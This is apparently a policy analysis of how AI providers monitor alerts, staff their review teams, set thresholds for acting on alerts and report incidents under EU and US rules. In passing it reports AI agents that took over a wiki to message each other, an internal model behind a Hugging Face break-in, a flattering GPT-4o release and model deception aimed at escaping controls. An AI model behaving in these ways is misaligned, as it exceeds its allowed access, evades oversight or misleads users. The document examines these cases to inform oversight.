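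A content reviewer who sees a message labelled "self-harm, 95%" is in a similar position to these doctors, although nobody has shown that the effect is the same size. A low score can also bias reviewers by making a worrying message look harmless. There is no sign of this bias in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees still argued about what the software's alert meant.

### Too many alerts, too few reviewers

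Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention as they receive more alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians for *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit. If the drop compounds, three extra reminders reduce acceptance by about two-thirds (1 − 0.7³). The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have involved sicker patients and busier clinicians, which could explain part of the drop.

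Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Most flags for a rare harm are false, so reviewers face the same conditions, and a provider that lowers its threshold to catch more cases will probably lose some of the gain to reviewers' inattention.

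Basic arithmetic sets a limit on how much people can review:

reviewers = flags per week × minutes per flag / (60 × hours of review per person per week)

Providers seldom publish how many flags their systems raise. However, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 4,900 a week. The table is based on assumed values of ten minutes per case and 30 hours of review per reviewer each week. Its last two rows apply the hypothetical 90%-sensitivity suicide-risk detector from the discussion of rare harms to 900 million weekly users.

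| What people review | Cases per week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every child-safety report | 4,900 | 27 |
| Ten flags for every such report | 49,000 | 270 |
| Suicide-risk flags, specificity 99.9% | 2.1 million | 11,700 |
| Suicide-risk flags, specificity 99% | 10.2 million | 56,700 |

A large company can afford a few hundred reviewers, but not tens of thousands for a single kind of harm, so it has to send most distressed users an automatic response and reserve its reviewers for a small minority. Improving the software saves more labour than speeding up review. Raising the software's specificity from 99% to 99.9% cuts the workload by nearly 80%, while halving the time per case cuts it by 50% and probably makes the decisions worse.

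A team that has just enough staff will still be slow, because flags arrive unevenly. In a simple model with one reviewer, random arrivals and cases of varying length, the average wait is:

wait = t · ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here *t* is the average time per case and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases. With ten-minute cases, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps people waiting 40 minutes on average. At 95%, the average wait is 190 minutes. Several reviewers sharing a queue will do better, but waits still rise steeply as their spare time shrinks. OpenAI aims to take less than an hour to review a possible alert to a trusted contact, so it needs reviewers who are sometimes idle.

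### Designing a better review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a staged review. Trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and dismiss it, act on it or pass it on. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

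The medical experiments support parts of this design. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the answer right when given a wrong suggestion, and the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied benefited from context. Specialists still make mistakes, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with one another about ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has not published how often its reviewers judge a threat correctly. That rate would be hard to measure because a successful intervention prevents the attack that would have confirmed the threat.

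Reviewers can also form an opinion before they see the software's score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 people. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. But in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI system whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, but when they disagreed with the system, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A provider could automatically send such disagreements to a second reviewer.

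If every case in the queue was flagged, reviewers may assume that the software has found something, even when its score is hidden. Adding some unflagged conversations prevents this and also reveals what the software misses. Some reviews include only flagged cases. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says that internal expert review happens only after a classifier flags possible abuse. Reviewers who see only these cases can correct false alarms but can't discover abuse that the classifier missed.

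A purely random sample finds few cases of a rare harm. The hypothetical detector with 99% specificity missed 150 of a million users, so a random sample of 3,000 unflagged users would contain 0.5 of them on average. If 100 of the 150 were among the 10,000 unflagged users with the highest scores, a sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about ten. The audit of the chatbot Ash used an LLM judge in much the same way. About one in six of the unflagged conversations that the judge picked out in September were real cases, compared with one in 100 in the random sample. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because a user who writes in a private code may get a very low score from both the classifier and the judge.

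The provider can also add cases to the queue for which it already knows the answer. This lets it measure how often each reviewer misses something, and makes it less unusual for reviewers to find something. In later experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

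Good judgement has no effect if nobody acts on it. Some OpenAI employees wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, and some testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, but in both cases the company decided otherwise. The best evidence that giving staff the authority to act helps comes from hospitals. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a programme in Michigan's intensive care units that included a checklist for inserting catheters and authority for staff to stop a doctor who skipped a step. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The programme changed several things at once and had no control group, so it is unknown how much of the fall was due to the authority to stop doctors.

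Having the authority to act doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The on-call staff who received the June alert about OpenAI's agents could have stopped the test, but they let it continue. Under OpenAI's newer rule, staff pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that the alarm is false. This works for a test because a needless pause only delays it. If the same default applied to police referrals, reviewers would report every user they couldn't clear in time, and they would report more innocent people the busier they were.

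## Which decisions should a signal trigger, and what do the rules require?

How strong a signal has to be depends on what people will do in response. It has to be stronger to justify a police visit than to pause a test, because an unnecessary visit can frighten or endanger someone who has done nothing wrong, while the test team would only lose a few hours.

### Weighing the harm against the cost of acting

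Suppose a harm will happen with probability *p* unless somebody steps in, and it would cause a loss *L*. Stepping in costs *C* and prevents the harm. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p · L, while acting costs C whether or not the danger was real. Acting is the better choice when:

p · L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile:

p > C / L

Flags from the hypothetical suicide-risk detector are right about 12% of the time. A review whose burden is 1% of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so a flag is enough to justify it. An action whose burden is half the loss needs a probability above 50%, so a flag alone does not justify it. If a second check raises the share of correct flags to 71%, that action becomes worthwhile. An organisation can therefore let a weak signal start a review and use the result to decide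 on anything more drastic.

This calculation assumes that every correct flag means a harm that will certainly happen and that the action will certainly prevent. In practice, most people who show signs of suicidal planning don't die, and an intervention often fails. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the correctly flagged users would otherwise die, that a review prevents one in ten of those deaths, and that the organisation values preventing a death at $10 million. The expected benefit of reviewing one flag is:

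0.12 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $10 million = $120

A ten-minute review probably costs less than that. An action that worked no better and did $500 of harm to each person flagged would not be worth taking. These figures are invented, but an organisation that doesn't estimate them is still assuming values for them.

### Why reversible steps need less evidence

Besides causing little loss, a pause gives people time to find out whether the danger is real. Suppose a monitor flags a possible serious fault in an AI system. Leaving a faulty system running would cause a loss of 100, withdrawing it for good would cause a loss of 20, and pausing it for a day to investigate would cause a loss of 1. If the investigation finds a fault, the organisation withdraws the system.

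| Decision | Loss if there is no fault | Loss if there is a fault | Expected loss if the chance of a fault is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Withdraw now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pause and investigate | 1 | 21 | 2 |

The expected loss from pausing is 1 + 20*p*. This is lower than the 100*p* from carrying on when *p* is above 1.25%, and lower than the 20 from immediate withdrawal when *p* is below 95%. An organisation that could only withdraw the system or leave it alone should withdraw it when *p* is above 20%. The option to pause lowers the threshold for acting to one-sixteenth of that, and the organisation should then withdraw the system without investigating only when *p* is above 95%.

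A less accurate investigation narrows the range of p in which pausing is best, but barely raises its lower end. If investigators miss one fault in five and restart the system after each miss, the expected loss from pausing becomes 1 + 36p. Pausing is then the best choice when p is between about 1.6% and 53%.

Slowing a system down or asking a person to approve its actions works the same way. OpenAI's rule that agent tests pause after a serious alert fits this reasoning well.

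A step that is easy to reverse can still have lasting effects. A hospital that pauses a sepsis model for a day may miss a patient whom the model would have flagged. A provider can easily lift a ban on an account, but the banned user may already have opened another one that the provider doesn't connect with the first. The ban then prevents little harm, and the provider loses track of what the user does next.

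### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody knows the probability of a harm that has never happened, but an estimate can still be useful if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If the range runs from 0.1% to 10%, we can't tell whether the probability is above a 2% threshold. It then makes more sense to gather better evidence or take an easy, reversible step than to argue about the best guess.

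The calculation also adds up costs and losses as though one person bore them all. A company bears the whole cost of delaying its product, while most of the harm from a dangerous release may fall on others. If the company would bear only a share *k* of the loss, through lawsuits or lost customers, its own interest is to act when:

p > C / (k · L)

If acting on a signal costs 1% of the possible loss and the company bears only 5% of that loss, its threshold for acting is a 20% probability of loss, instead of the 1% it would be if the company bore the whole loss. A manager could do this calculation correctly and still impose a risk that the people exposed to it would never accept. Fines and legal duties can raise the company's share of the loss, and reporting requirements let outsiders see the evidence.

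### The European Union's delayed rules

Three articles of the AI Act govern signals about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems they use, Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data after the sale, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act's text with the latest amendments marked.

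The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made those amendments and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed Article 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Deployers therefore have no duty under Article 26 yet.

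The amendment did not delay Articles 72 and 73. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, they became applicable on 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in many regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The amended Article 111 also exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly after the delayed dates. Read literally, this would also exempt almost every high-risk system now on the market from Articles 72 and 73. How these provisions interact is unclear, and a cautious provider would start monitoring anyway. The European Commission doesn't have to publish its guidance on monitoring plans until 2 September 2027.

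A hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the EU's AI Act indefinitely, according to Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the Act and is quoted in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). Critics expect companies to rush risky products onto the market before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

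A drop in accuracy alone will not require a report. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts misclassifications, large falls in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But the malfunction must also lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. An indirect link is enough, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. A hospital's sepsis model could therefore deteriorate for months without a reportable incident until a patient was seriously harmed as a result.

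### Rules for the most capable models

The delay doesn't affect Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets deadlines for these reports. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough for the deadlines to start running. The code also requires providers to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

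California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths and injuries from a loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

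US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices such as testing before use, ongoing monitoring and human oversight, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

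| Rule | What to collect | What triggers a report | How fast | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (delayed) | Observations of the system in use, and its logs for at least six months | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | Without undue delay for a risk, immediately for an incident | The deployer, which must suspend use if it finds such a risk |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Data on performance over the system's lifetime, under a written plan | Nothing by itself, but the data may reveal an incident | No deadline | The provider |
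| AI Act, Article 73 | Findings from an investigation of the incident | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider, then the national authority |
| EU code of practice | Incident details, causes and corrective measures | A serious incident that the model may have caused | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The provider, then the AI Office |
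| SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk, including from use inside the company | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer |
| M-25-21 | Results of tests and periodic human reviews | No duty to report incidents to an outside body | No deadline | The agency, whose Chief AI Officer can waive a practice |

Under the EU code, a provider also sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, oversees some high-risk systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, and their providers report incidents to it.

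A suspicion should be enough to trigger a report, because filing one is a small burden on a company compared with a second incident that a warning might have prevented. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for staying silent, though fear of bad publicity remains.

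### A case with no clear deadline

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and posted roughly 18,000 messages to each other there over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways it did not intend.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission later received a report but would not say when. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied. SB 53's clause on deception might cover similar behaviour, but only if the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

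Another gap is that Article 55 applies only after a provider has put a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. As companies run more agents on their own research, a rule that depends on release will cover a shrinking share of what the most capable models do.

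All of these deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so a company with a poor monitor will learn of fewer incidents and have less to report. *AI Act Incident Notification* says the reporting party itself judges whether an incident is serious, and Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* says the code leaves providers some leeway over the criteria.

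Regulators could correct for this by checking the monitors, but the rules set few standards to check them against. El Filali and Bedar point out that Article 55 requires model evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without saying what these are. US guidance similarly calls for testing without defining how much is enough. El Filali and Bedar see good reasons for this restraint, because detailed technical rules would quickly become outdated. But none of the rules in the table sets a minimum sensitivity for a monitor, so a company could have all the required procedures and still miss most incidents.

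The AI Office can run its own investigations, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit with these powers had 36 people in early August, according to The Next Web, so it will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

### What developers have promised

Developers also set their own thresholds in frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. The EU code and SB 53 both require such a framework but let the developer choose the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria.

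| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it set thresholds with words such as "severe" and gave no measurable definition. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

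These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues did the assessment at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to develop the standard behind the criteria, so a low score partly means that a company has organised its work differently. But the right-hand column is hard to dismiss, because it contains only commitments that at least one company has already made. A company that made all of them, across all four areas, would score 54% overall, three times the median.

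The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic show how few thresholds are numbers:

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AI self-improvement is "Critical" if a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Until February 2026, a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) required a full new assessment. |
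| Based on judgement | Whether a model gives meaningful help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Whether a model could replace rare weapons experts |
| Who decides | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can intervene | The board can reverse a decision | The board must approve changes to the policy |

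The numbers mostly define a harm or determine when testing starts. People still decide whether a model is too dangerous to release by weighing several kinds of evidence, partly because strong models score near the maximum on many of the tests. At both companies, the people who make that decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

Both frameworks also make allowances for competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not help if rivals carried on. It now offers a delay only under narrower conditions, including that it leads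 AI development. The argument may be right about what one company can achieve, but if every company accepts it, a release by the least careful one could loosen the standards of all the others.

### Fixed triggers or discretion?

With a fixed trigger, a company decides how to respond to a signal before anyone knows which product the response will delay. Staff can prepare for the response, outsiders can check whether the company kept its word, and a manager under pressure to release has less room to argue. When OpenAI's leaders had discretion over whether to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, they gave good test results more weight than their testers' unease.

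A badly chosen trigger can fail just as predictably. OpenAI's old rule on police referrals apparently excluded the Tumbler Ridge account. A person free to consider the whole conversation might have referred it to the police. With a fixed trigger, everyone can also see exactly which number to stay below.

Measurement error is another difficulty. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model completes at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% will miss the trigger almost half the time. If the company lowers the trigger to 40 tasks, that model will miss it only about 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 35%, well below the level of concern, will reach it about one time in six. Stelling and colleagues recommend such a safety margin. The extra false alarms matter little if the first response is a short pause.

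The calculation about pausing suggests a way to combine fixed triggers with discretion. A fixed trigger could automatically start the reversible step, such as stopping a rollout and opening an investigation, and people would then decide what happens next. They could always act more cautiously than the rule requires, but lifting the pause would require a written reason from someone who isn't responsible for the release. The company could still consider context, but it would be harder to ignore a warning just because the launch date is close.

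That arrangement needs people with separate roles. Under the EU code, providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying and offers a detailed checklist. Under the code, the people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, without which a right to object would have little effect.

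A company can rewrite its own triggers, and it will be most tempted to when one is about to delay a product. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that missing change logs made it hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.
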